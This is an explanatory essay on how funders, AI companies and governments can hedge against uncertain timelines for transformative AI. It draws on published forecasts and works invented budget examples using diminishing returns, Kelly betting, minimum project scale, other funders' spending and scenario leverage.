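# Small hedges against one's own best estimate in AI strategy decisions

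## What a best estimate leaves out, and what counts as a hedge

Hedging, in AI strategy, means putting resources into a future that one thinks unlikely, in order to lose less if it happens. Funders, AI companies and governments need to hedge because they have to plan around the arrival of transformative AI, and nobody knows when it will arrive. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. A person's "timelines" are the probabilities they assign to the possible arrival dates, and short or long timelines are scenarios in which AI arrives early or late. A best estimate is the date or scenario that an actor would name if allowed only one, usually the median or the most likely value.

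Suppose a foundation has $100 million to give away this year, and its staff's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2034. One applicant wants to write emergency plans that a government could use within months. Another wants to found a research field, which will take ten years to produce much. The median is of little help in choosing between them, because it means only that arrival is as likely before 2034 as after. The staff also need to know how likely arrival is within the next two years and how likely it is after 2045, and two foundations with the same median could differ widely on both.

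### One distribution and its summaries

In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, works through a real probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The forecast is by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whom many regard as a leading voice for short timelines.

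The mode, or single likeliest year, was 2028. Kokotajlo nevertheless gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the date with half the probability on either side, was 2030. The mode comes first because the curve climbs steeply to its peak and then falls away slowly over decades, so that the later years hold a great deal of probability between them although no one of them holds much. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential term:

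| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | 100% |

The most likely year for AI to arrive is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, so "plan for the most likely case" means different things depending on whether the planner counts in years or terms. A government that prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one (28% that AI came sooner and 37% that it came later). Ord objects that such a plan rules out hedging against early arrival and gives up whatever a late arrival would have allowed.

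Ord expects that if transformative AI came in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, a burst bubble might have displaced today's leading companies, and China might have built its own chip industry in response to export controls. A plan closely tailored to one of these situations could be nearly useless in the other.

Ord uses his own decision about a book to show how a plan can use the whole probability distribution. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's March figures, which concern a slightly different milestone, it would keep a little under half. A writer who planned only for 2028 would have dropped the project, while one who planned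 only for Ord's median of 2038 would have applied no discount.

Confusion between mode and median has already caused trouble in public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by the time the writing ended. Many media outlets nonetheless reported 2027 as a precise prediction. Ord worried that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the forecasters and perhaps everyone associated with them.

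### Why the distribution should be broad

Ord holds that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and his first argument is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who holds a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that a peer who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, but Ord observes that among peers this happens half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a position to judge.

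Ord's second argument is that each expert is unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their three probability curves had the same shape and overlapped considerably. Ord thinks averaging the three probabilities for each year would be a reasonable way to combine them. The leading estimates that Epoch AI collected that year all had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. Ord's own interval is 3 to 100 years until AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned.

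The argument from disagreement depends heavily on the forecasters being peers, and forecasters whose records differ do not deserve equal weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to shift the mixture towards earlier dates, but a weaker reason to narrow it, because 18 months of results provide little evidence about who is right on 2040. Some of the apparent spread also comes from differences in definition, since Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different things, and Ord grants that loose terms make stated timelines hard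 to compare. Such differences don't explain the width of Kokotajlo's interval, though, which was more than twenty years for one person's forecast of one milestone.

Ord warns officials against two misuses of this uncertainty. The first is to hear that the credible range is wide and pick whichever date in it is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The second is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain, so officials who wait are in practice choosing those responses.

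### Forecasts as of late 2026

The March figures were soon out of date. On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, a shift of more than a year within three months. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also made explicit that their forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

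A larger change came in November, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that a 50% chance before 2029. For the milestone in Ord's chart, AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, they put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35% to 65%, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In March Kokotajlo had given it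 only a 27% chance by 2028, the year he considered most likely.

In the same update, Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive distribution from their model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. One miss does not prove that their forecasts generally give extreme outcomes too little probability, but an actor who had prepared only for outcomes with at least a 5% chance would have been unprepared for this one.

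Others moved less, or not at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worried on 18 November that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Four days later Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that outdoes experts in every field may depend on data from outside AI research. Ord's latest published numbers are from 2 July, when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Ord's median was still 2038, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

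The medians of serious forecasters remain about a decade apart, and some have moved by a year or more within a few months. A foundation cannot revise a five-year grant or a hiring plan as quickly as it can revise a forecast. Mowshowitz concludes that, whoever is right, a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

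### Hedges, bets and portfolios

A fallback of that kind is a hedge. To state the idea exactly, let *m* be the scenario an actor takes as its best estimate and *s* a scenario it thinks unlikely. Let *b* be the division of the budget that does best if *m* happens, let *x* be some other division, and write V(*x*, *s*) for the good that *x* does if *s* happens. Moving from *b* to *x* is a hedge against *s* when the actor does it to limit the loss in *s*, so that V(*x*, *s*) is greater than V(*b*, *s*). The price is whatever the move costs if the best estimate comes true, V(*b*, *m*) − V(*x*, *m*). If these are the only two scenarios and *s* has probability *p*, the hedge raises expected value when

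*p* × [V(*x*, *s*) − V(*b*, *s*)] > (1 − *p*) × [V(*b*, *m*) − V(*x*, *m*)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the foundation moves $10 million of its $100 million into emergency planning. The move does 3 units less good if AI arrives around the median date, and 20 units more if AI arrives within two years. The expected gain equals the expected loss when the probability of early arrival is 3/23, or about 13%. A foundation that cares only about expected value should therefore make the move if it puts that probability at 15%, but not if it puts it at 10%.

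A bet concentrates resources on one scenario at the expense of the others. If the foundation had moved $90 million, it would have been betting on early arrival, and it would have done badly if its own best estimate proved right. Whether an activity is a bet or a hedge also depends on whose portfolio we consider. A portfolio is the whole set of activities among which an actor or a community divides its resources. A researcher who spends a career on work that pays off only after 2040 is making a bet with that career, but the same career may be a hedge for the wider community. Ord drew this conclusion himself in July. Wiblin summarises his view as being that somebody should be addressing each plausible timeframe, but individuals need not each hedge against all of them.

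The word "hedge" comes from finance, where it has a narrower meaning. A financial hedge is an asset that pays when another loses value. An airline, for example, might buy contracts that gain value if fuel prices rise, then spend the gains on fuel. An emergency plan for early AI has no counterparty and pays no money, and it is useful only if someone has written it before the event. A foundation could also hold a true financial hedge, such as shares in chip makers, if those shares rose in just the scenarios where its grantees needed more money and there was still time to spend it.

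A hedge in AI strategy also differs from insurance because it has to make the loss itself smaller rather than compensate for it. An insurer can compensate the few people who suffer a misfortune because it collects premiums from many whose misfortunes are largely independent. Transformative AI would come only once and affect everyone, so there would be no pool to draw on, and compensation would be worth little after a catastrophe.

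Diversification is the easiest of these to mistake for a hedge. A foundation that funds ten laboratories, each on a different five-year project, is protected against the failure of any one of them. But if transformative AI arrives in two years, all ten will finish too late. Whether the grants hedge against a scenario the foundation fears depends on how the projects would fare in it, and even a large number of projects can rely on the same assumption about when transformative AI will arrive.

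### Ord's sense of the word, and its baseline

In the Forethought essay, Ord uses "hedging" in a somewhat different sense, to mean shifting a portfolio "to focus somewhat more on short timelines than the raw probabilities would warrant". His reason is that the world is least prepared for AI arriving early. He recommends this hedge to governments, academics and civil society, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone further and begun to bet on short timelines.

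Judging whether spending is "more than the raw probabilities would warrant" requires a baseline, and the natural one is spending in proportion to probability. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a foundation with $100 million would start from $28 million for arrival by January 2029. Ord's 80% interval leaves about 10% for roughly the same period, which gives a baseline nearer $10 million. A foundation that spent $20 million on early arrival would be hedging by Ord's probabilities but spending less than the baseline by Kokotajlo's. It would be much further below the baseline on the November forecasts, which give 35% to 65% for arrival before 2028. Setting the baseline also requires a rule for counting work that helps whenever AI arrives, such as better security at AI companies, and some knowledge of what everyone else is spending. Ord says he is unsure whether the community has gone from hedging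 to betting, because the full portfolio is hard to know.

Five million dollars for a scenario with a 20% probability is a hedge in the general sense, because it limits a loss, but not in Ord's sense, because it is less than the proportional share. For somebody who now thinks 2027 is the most likely year, the unlikely scenario is a late arrival, and the hedge is money for slow work such as building institutions. The proportional share is the best division only under particular assumptions about how quickly returns fall and how much a dollar achieves in each scenario.

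Before the foundation moves its $10 million, it therefore needs to estimate how much that last $10 million would achieve if it stayed in the main plan, and how much more it could do in the unlikely scenario, if that scenario happened. The staff also need to judge whether the scenario is probable enough to matter and how far they trust the probability they have given it. They should ask whether the work has to start now or could wait for better evidence, and whether somebody else is already paying for it. If they do not trust their probabilities at all, they will need another way to choose, such as comparing how badly each plan could turn out.

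## Diminishing returns: when maximising expected value already spreads the money

Diminishing returns can give a funder good reason to spend money on unlikely futures, even if it isn't cautious and trusts its own forecasts. Returns diminish when each further dollar spent on a scenario achieves less than the one before. The hundredth million dollars spent on the likeliest scenario may then do less expected good than the first million spent on an unlikely one, in which case a funder that only maximises expected value will divide its budget. How much the unlikely scenario gets depends largely on how fast the returns fall.

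### The allocation rule

Operations researchers have worked on problems of this kind for decades. An early example is Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, on how to divide a limited effort between two related tasks. For a funder with budget *B*, let *p*ᵢ be the probability of scenario *i*, *v*ᵢ the value at stake in it, and *x*ᵢ the amount the funder spends on preparing for it. A function *f* describes how much good the spending does if the scenario happens. The funder chooses the amounts to maximise

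Σ *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ × *f*(*x*ᵢ), subject to Σ *x*ᵢ = *B*.

Now suppose the funder moves one dollar from scenario *j* to scenario *i*. It gains *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ × *f*′(*x*ᵢ), where *f*′ is the marginal return, or the good done by the next dollar. It loses the same expression for *j*. If the gain exceeds the loss, the move was worth making and the old division was not the best one. At the best division no such move helps, so the expected marginal return must be equal wherever the funder spends anything:

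*p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ × *f*′(*x*ᵢ) = λ.

The number λ is what the last dollar of the budget achieves. A scenario gets nothing if even its first dollar would achieve less than λ.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, has described its planning in similar terms. It ranks potential grants by cost-effectiveness and sets a bar, corresponding to λ, that a grant must clear.

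### A worked example

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and divides the future into three scenarios (all numbers here are invented). It gives a 15% chance to short timelines (transformative AI before 2029), 55% to medium timelines (2029 to 2045) and 30% to long timelines (after 2045). The value at stake is the same in all three. Any difference in leverage, meaning the good a dollar does if the scenario happens, would be reflected in *v*.

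If returns are linear, *f*(*x*) = *x*, the marginal return never falls. The best use of the first dollar is then also the best use of every later dollar, so the whole budget goes to medium timelines.

If returns are logarithmic, *f*(*x*) = log *x*, the marginal return is 1/*x*. Setting *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ equal to λ for every *i* makes each amount *x*ᵢ proportional to *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ. If the values at stake are equal, the foundation spends in proportion to probability.

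The power laws, *f*(*x*) = *x*^*a* with *a* between 0 and 1, lie between these cases. The marginal return is *a* × *x*^(*a*−1), and solving for *x* gives shares proportional to (*p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ)^(1/(1−*a*)). For square-root returns *a* is ½, so the exponent is 2 and the shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities. The squares of 15, 55 and 30 are 225, 3,025 and 900, which add up to 4,150, so the shares are about 5%, 73% and 22%.

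| Returns | Short ($m) | Medium ($m) | Long ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *x* | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Power law, *x*^0.625 | 3 | 81 | 16 |
| Square root, √*x* | 5 | 73 | 22 |
| Logarithmic, log *x* | 15 | 55 | 30 |
| Steeper than logarithmic, −1/*x* | 23 | 44 | 33 |

A foundation that spends 5% of its budget on a scenario it considers 15% likely may therefore be taking the scenario exactly as seriously as it should. Ord's kind of hedge, which puts more into short timelines than their probability would warrant, requires either that returns fall faster than logarithmically, as in the last row, or that a dollar do more good in the short scenario than in the others.

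With square-root returns, the best division achieves 17% more expected good than putting everything into medium timelines, and most of that gain comes from also funding long timelines. Moving the $5 million for short timelines to the other two would reduce expected good by less than 3%. The foundation also loses little by misjudging the curve slightly. If it splits its money 15/55/30, it forgoes about 2% of the achievable expected good when returns really follow a square root, but a quarter when they are linear.

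The formula assigns each dollar to a single scenario, although some work pays off in several. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives the example of US government policy work, which matters on nearly all timelines. By the marginal rule, when the money is divided in the best way, an extra dollar of work specialised for any one of the three scenarios has the same expected value, λ. A dollar of general work that is half as effective as specialised work in all three scenarios is therefore worth 1.5λ. The foundation should spend its next dollar on general work as long as that work is more than a third as effective as specialised work in each scenario.

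### Kelly's betting rule

The same proportional split also arises in gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire and can still bet at the original odds. Betting everything on every tip would maximise the gambler's expected wealth, but in a long enough series one tip is certain to be wrong, and the gambler would then lose everything. Kelly therefore maximised the long-run growth rate of the gambler's capital, which means maximising the expected logarithm of capital at each bet. The gambler does this by spreading the capital over the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler in effect puts 60% on the team it names and 40% on the other, which at even odds amounts to a net stake of 20% on the named team.

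Kelly also found that the gambler can ignore the posted odds, provided the track takes no cut. The odds multiply the bet inside the logarithm, so they only add a constant. In the funder's problem, the value at stake multiplies the logarithm itself, so a scenario with twice as much at stake gets twice the weight.

Kelly's justification for his formula does not carry over to a foundation. His gambler maximises the logarithm of capital because he reinvests, so each result multiplies the capital available for the next bet. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and who cannot reinvest his winnings. This second gambler, he concluded, should bet the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return. A foundation preparing for transformative AI resembles the second gambler more than the first, because the event happens once and a successful grant does not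 add to the endowment. Such a foundation has reason to split its money in proportion to probability only if the work it funds has roughly logarithmic returns.

### How fast returns fall in practice

There is a theoretical case that research and lobbying have such returns. Cotton-Barratt's essay *Areas of endeavour*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a field made up of many separate problems. The problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, with about as many at each order, and the harder ones are no more valuable. People solve the easy problems first. The next group costs ten times as much to solve and yields roughly the same total benefit, so each doubling of total spending does roughly the same amount of good.

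The result does not depend much on the order in which people tackle the problems. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on everything in parallel because nobody knows which problems are easy. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return after 1,000 units of resources was about one quarter of what it was after 200. Logarithmic returns would make it one fifth. The logarithmic approximation is less accurate at the beginning and end of a field, and it fails where one discovery is far more important than all the others. The inaccuracy at the beginning matters for hedges, because work on a scenario that most people think unlikely is often at that stage.

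*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives power-law returns in another way. It assumes that the quality of ways to spend money follows a power law, with very good ones rare and mediocre ones plentiful, and that the funder takes the best first. The marginal return then falls by a constant percentage, η, for each 1% increase in total spending. η is 0 for linear returns, 0.5 for square-root returns and 1 for logarithmic returns. The exponent in the allocation formula becomes 1/η.

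The same post reports two values that Open Philanthropy has used. In 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, with an η of 0.375, and for grantmaking in general it tends to assume logarithmic returns. In the invented example, about $2.5 million goes to short timelines under the first value (the second row of the table, before rounding) and $15 million under the second. A foundation that fully accepted the probabilities could therefore defend hedges that differ sixfold. There is also no particular reason to expect returns to emergency planning for early AI to follow the same curve as returns to malaria nets.

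A low η also makes the division more sensitive to the forecast. Doubling a scenario's probability doubles its weight if returns are logarithmic, quadruples it if they follow a square root, and multiplies it by more than six if η is 0.375. A funder whose returns diminish slowly should expect to move a lot of money each time it revises its timelines.

Returns can also diminish at different rates in different scenarios. Open Philanthropy pointed out that when its assets change, spending should change more than proportionally in areas where returns fall slowly, and less than proportionally in the others. So if the foundation's budget fell by a fifth, the budget of an emergency-planning programme that quickly runs out of good opportunities should fall by less than a fifth.

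### When an unlikely scenario gets nothing

Both log *x* and √*x* have an infinitely steep slope at zero, so the first dollar spent on any scenario is infinitely productive. The formula therefore gives something to every scenario with a probability above zero, however absurd. In any real programme, the first dollar has a finite value. If that value is below λ, the scenario gets nothing.

Suppose instead that the first $50 million spent on a scenario achieves 63% of all that money could ever achieve there, and each further $50 million achieves 63% of what remains. The function is 1 − *e*^(−*x*/50), with *x* in millions. With the same three probabilities, a foundation with less than about $100 million should spend nothing on short timelines, because every dollar would achieve more in expectation on medium or long timelines. A foundation with $200 million should spend about $33 million on short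 timelines. Two funders with identical beliefs can therefore disagree about whether to hedge at all only because one has more money.

*ZEBRA* (2026), which divides a budget among the phases of a language-model pipeline, gives the general solution for curves of this type. A phase receives nothing exactly when its first dollar would improve quality less than the same dollar spent elsewhere. *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance* (2018) examines how an observer should divide attention among items that may or may not matter. When the first unit of attention has finite value, the best strategy ignores items that are sufficiently unlikely to matter. Dividing attention in proportion to each item's probability of mattering still did substantially better than dividing it equally.

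Kelly's gambler does the same as soon as the track takes a cut. The gambler then holds back part of the capital, which is safe whatever the result. Because this reserve prevents ruin, the gambler bets nothing on outcomes whose probability multiplied by their odds is too low.

### Minimum scale and S-shaped returns

Under all these curves the first dollar is the most productive, but for many projects it is the least productive. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, describe S-shaped returns, where small investments accomplish little, a middle range brings most of the results, and returns diminish after that. For instance, a few vaccinations hardly slow an epidemic, while vaccinating a large part of the population protects nearly everyone. They also cite data on more than 4,000 lines of business, in which the chance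 of obtaining any patent rises with research spending along an S-shaped curve.

The worked example has two identical projects, each of which needs 1 unit of money for its full benefit. A tenth of a unit yields less than 1% of the benefit, and half a unit yields a third. If the total budget is below 1 unit, the best plan gives everything to one project. Between 1 and about 1.2 units, it funds both projects unequally, and as the budget grows, it gives less to the favoured project and more to the other until the amounts are equal. It splits any larger budget equally. A funder with little money and S-shaped returns therefore maximises expected value by concentrating its spending.

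The $5 million hedge from the square-root example may be too small to achieve anything. Suppose that preparing for short timelines takes a standing team of specialists with secure premises, and that the team cannot operate below some minimum budget. Above the minimum, returns follow the square root as before. If the minimum is $10 million, the foundation should spend $10 million, twice what the smooth formula recommended. If the minimum is $30 million, it should spend nothing on the short scenario and divide the money between the other two. In both cases, spending $5 million would buy nothing in the short scenario and take money from the others. The break-even minimum, above which the foundation should not fund the team, is a little over $20 million.

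A funder that adjusts its budget step by step from $5 million would see that the last dollar achieved nothing, cut the programme, and never learn that $10 million would have been worth spending. The equal-marginal rule finds the best division only when returns diminish throughout. Some goods are useful only in sufficient quantity, such as bandwidth for a video call or votes in a first-past-the-post election. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, prove that the general problem of allocating such goods is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. With only three scenarios, the funder can easily list each combination of programmes to run at or above their minimum, work out the best division for each combination, and compare the totals.

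The minimum applies to the project's whole budget, whoever pays it. A small grant to a team that already has $40 million has ordinary diminishing returns. A gift smaller than the minimum can still have expected value if nobody knows how much others will give. *The one charity theorem*, an informal essay on dividing donations, gives the example of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where a project goes ahead only if pledges reach a set amount, so one donor's pledge slightly raises the chance that it will. A token sum is wasted if the funder is the only one paying, or if all the other possible donors also give token sums.

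### Whose portfolio to balance

Few funders are alone in a field, and what others already spend changes the best allocation. If others spend *s*ᵢ on scenario *i* and the funder adds *x*ᵢ, logarithmic returns become *f* = log(*x*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ). Engineers use a method called "water-filling" to solve a problem of this form when they divide transmission power among radio channels. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Al-Izzi and colleagues, provides computer code for it.

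Suppose that others already spend $60 million on short timelines, $30 million on medium and $10 million on long ones. The foundation's $100 million brings the field's total to $200 million. With probabilities of 15%, 55% and 30%, the ideal division of that total is $30 million, $110 million and $60 million. Short timelines already have twice their ideal amount, so the foundation should add nothing there. The other two scenarios will then have $140 million between them, which should be split in the ratio 55 to 30, or about $91 million for medium timelines and $49 million for long ones. After subtracting what others spend, the foundation should put about $61 million into medium timelines and $39 million into long ones.

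| | Short ($m) | Medium ($m) | Long ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others already spend | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| The foundation adds | 0 | 61 | 39 |
| Field total | 60 | 91 | 49 |

The foundation no longer needs its own hedge against short timelines, even though its beliefs have not changed, because others already spend enough on them. Ignoring that spending and splitting its money 15/55/30 would have been as bad as taking about $13 million from the field. If the others' spending on short timelines fell below about $25 million, the foundation should start to contribute. If it fell to zero, the foundation should put in $21 million, which is more than it would spend based on its probabilities alone.

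### The case against diversifying at all

Steven Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argues that people who give small sums to several charities are making a mistake. Someone who gives $100 to CARE, which fights poverty, has judged that CARE will do more good with it than the American Cancer Society would. The gift is far too small to change that comparison, so the second $100 should go to CARE as well. Suppose a donor who plans to support both charities hears that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. Few donors would respond by skipping their own gift to CARE, and Landsburg argues that having given the first $100 themselves is no better a reason to switch charities. He suspects that people diversify for the satisfaction of having helped many causes.

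*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small donor maximises expected value by giving everything to one charity. Any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so the returns to a small donation are roughly linear, and with linear returns it is best to put all the money in one place. Uncertainty about which charity is best does not change this, because the donor can include it in the expected values. Being unsure when transformative AI will arrive is therefore no reason for a small donor to spread donations across charities suited to different timelines.

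The reply is that some donors are not small, and in the invented field we can calculate how large a donor must be before splitting makes sense. With others spending 60/30/10, a dollar for long timelines does 12 times as much expected good as a dollar for short timelines and 1.6 times as much as one for medium timelines. A donor with $10,000 should therefore give all of it to long timelines, even while thinking medium timelines nearly twice as likely, and so should any donor with up to about $6.4 million. At that point long timelines have $16.4 million, and another dollar there does no more expected good than one for medium timelines, so a donor with more should fund both. Only a donor with more than $300 million should also fund short timelines. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, accepts Landsburg's reasoning as a strong starting point and makes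 the same exception for very large gifts and very small charities. It also lists reasons to diversify that are unrelated to returns, such as the morale of donors who would hate to find that all their giving had achieved little.

Landsburg's advice can also fail when many small donors follow it together, even though it is sound for each of them. *Diversity In Giving*, a blog post, observes that if everyone gave only to the same best charity, that charity would soon have more money than it could use well. In the example, 1,000 donors with $10,000 each would overshoot the $6.4 million by more than half if they all acted on the same figures in the same week.

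### Specialising, and leaving the hedge to others

One career, like one donation, is small relative to a field, but people also differ in what they can do. Delaney holds that people should specialise in different timelines even if they all assign the same probabilities to them. Staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, because they can act immediately, and high-school students on longer ones. Suppose a company employee can do 3 units of good a year in short-timelines work and 1 in long-timelines work, and a student the reverse. If each divides the year equally, together they achieve 2 units in each area. If each specialises, they achieve 3 in each, so the pair is better prepared for both scenarios even though neither person has hedged.

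This works only if somebody keeps track of the total funding. Suppose the $60 million for short timelines in the example comes from three foundations that give $20 million each. All three can see that the field needs only $30 million there, and each correctly reasons that $40 million would remain if it alone moved its money elsewhere. If all three move their money in the same month, nothing remains. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or mistaken about timelines, because each assumed that the others would stay put. The foundations can prevent it by announcing changes in advance or by withdrawing one at a time.

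A funder may also be wrong about what others are doing. Delaney suggests an analysis of how much of the AI safety community's effort goes to each timeline, and without one the *s*ᵢ in the formula are guesses. In the example, if the foundation thinks there is even a 13% chance that others spend $5 million on short timelines rather than $60 million, the first dollar it spends there is worth as much as its last dollar elsewhere. If the chance is any higher, it should hedge by spending something on short timelines, even if it still expects others to have covered them.

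The usefulness of a dollar can also depend on who gives it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that a policy group's funders affect its influence, so a right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors. Many grantees also want less than half of their funding to come from any one source. Partly for these reasons, Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety spending of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it published that estimate, but if such gaps exist, marginal returns across the field are far from equal, and a funder who adds up other people's dollars will overestimate how well a scenario is covered.

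Unlike Landsburg's donor, the largest funder in a field provides much of the field's funding, so if it neglects a scenario, few others have the money to make up for it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other funders can correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research, and by October 2025 it was trying to catch up. In the meantime, a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been independently funding some of that research.

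## Leverage: how much a resource achieves if the scenario happens

A dollar can do more good in one scenario than in another, though the invented foundation has so far assumed otherwise. An emergency plan, for example, could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives before 2029, when few governments will have one, and hardly at all if it arrives in 2050, after others have written better plans. How much of the budget a scenario deserves depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is the good a dollar does if the scenario happens. An unlikely scenario can therefore deserve the largest share.

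Suppose the foundation decides that a dollar does three times as much good on short timelines as on the others. In the allocation formula with logarithmic returns, the weights of 15, 55 and 30 become 45, 55 and 30. The $100 million divides into about $35 million for short timelines, $42 million for medium and $23 million for long. Short timelines would get the largest share if their leverage were more than about 3.7 times (55/15) that of the others. With square-root returns, the formula squares the weights, so the same tripling raises the short share from $5 million to $34 million.

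Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving did a calculation of this kind with real estimates in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (June 2026). Levin thinks planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will pass a technical milestone. Levin started from a rough distribution that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation, then tripled the weight of the years before 2029 and cut the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

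| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The period that starts with the smallest share ends up with the largest, and the one that starts with the largest ends up with the smallest. Levin concedes that the multipliers may be totally wrong, because they come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey.

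Some decisions can tolerate that much error, though a funder dividing a budget needs a better estimate. Levin's example is a two-year master's degree, starting in January 2027, that would make someone in policy 40% more effective until 2036. Without any adjustment for leverage, the student misses the 15% of importance that falls before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036, which is 18%, so the degree is just worth taking. Tripling early leverage raises the loss to 45 and leaves the gain at 18. The loss exceeds the gain once the multiplier passes 1.2, so the student needs to know whether early leverage is noticeably higher, but not whether it is two or four times as high.

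### Reasons to expect more leverage on short timelines

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on its risks, and each person's work will make up more of the total. Delaney adds that the world is not taking an early arrival very seriously, so those who do have unusual influence. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the argument into a formula. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. The value of work on early AI (S) relative to late AI (L) is then

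[*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*n*(S)/*n*(L)] × [*r*(L)/*r*(S)],

where *p* is the probability of facing each problem and *n* measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be.

Cotton-Barratt counted AI within 20 years as early and AI 20 to 70 years away as late, and collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates of the three factors were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on early AI therefore looked about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though the median estimate of its relative likelihood was only 0.22. The answers varied widely, and the product is 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every factor and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

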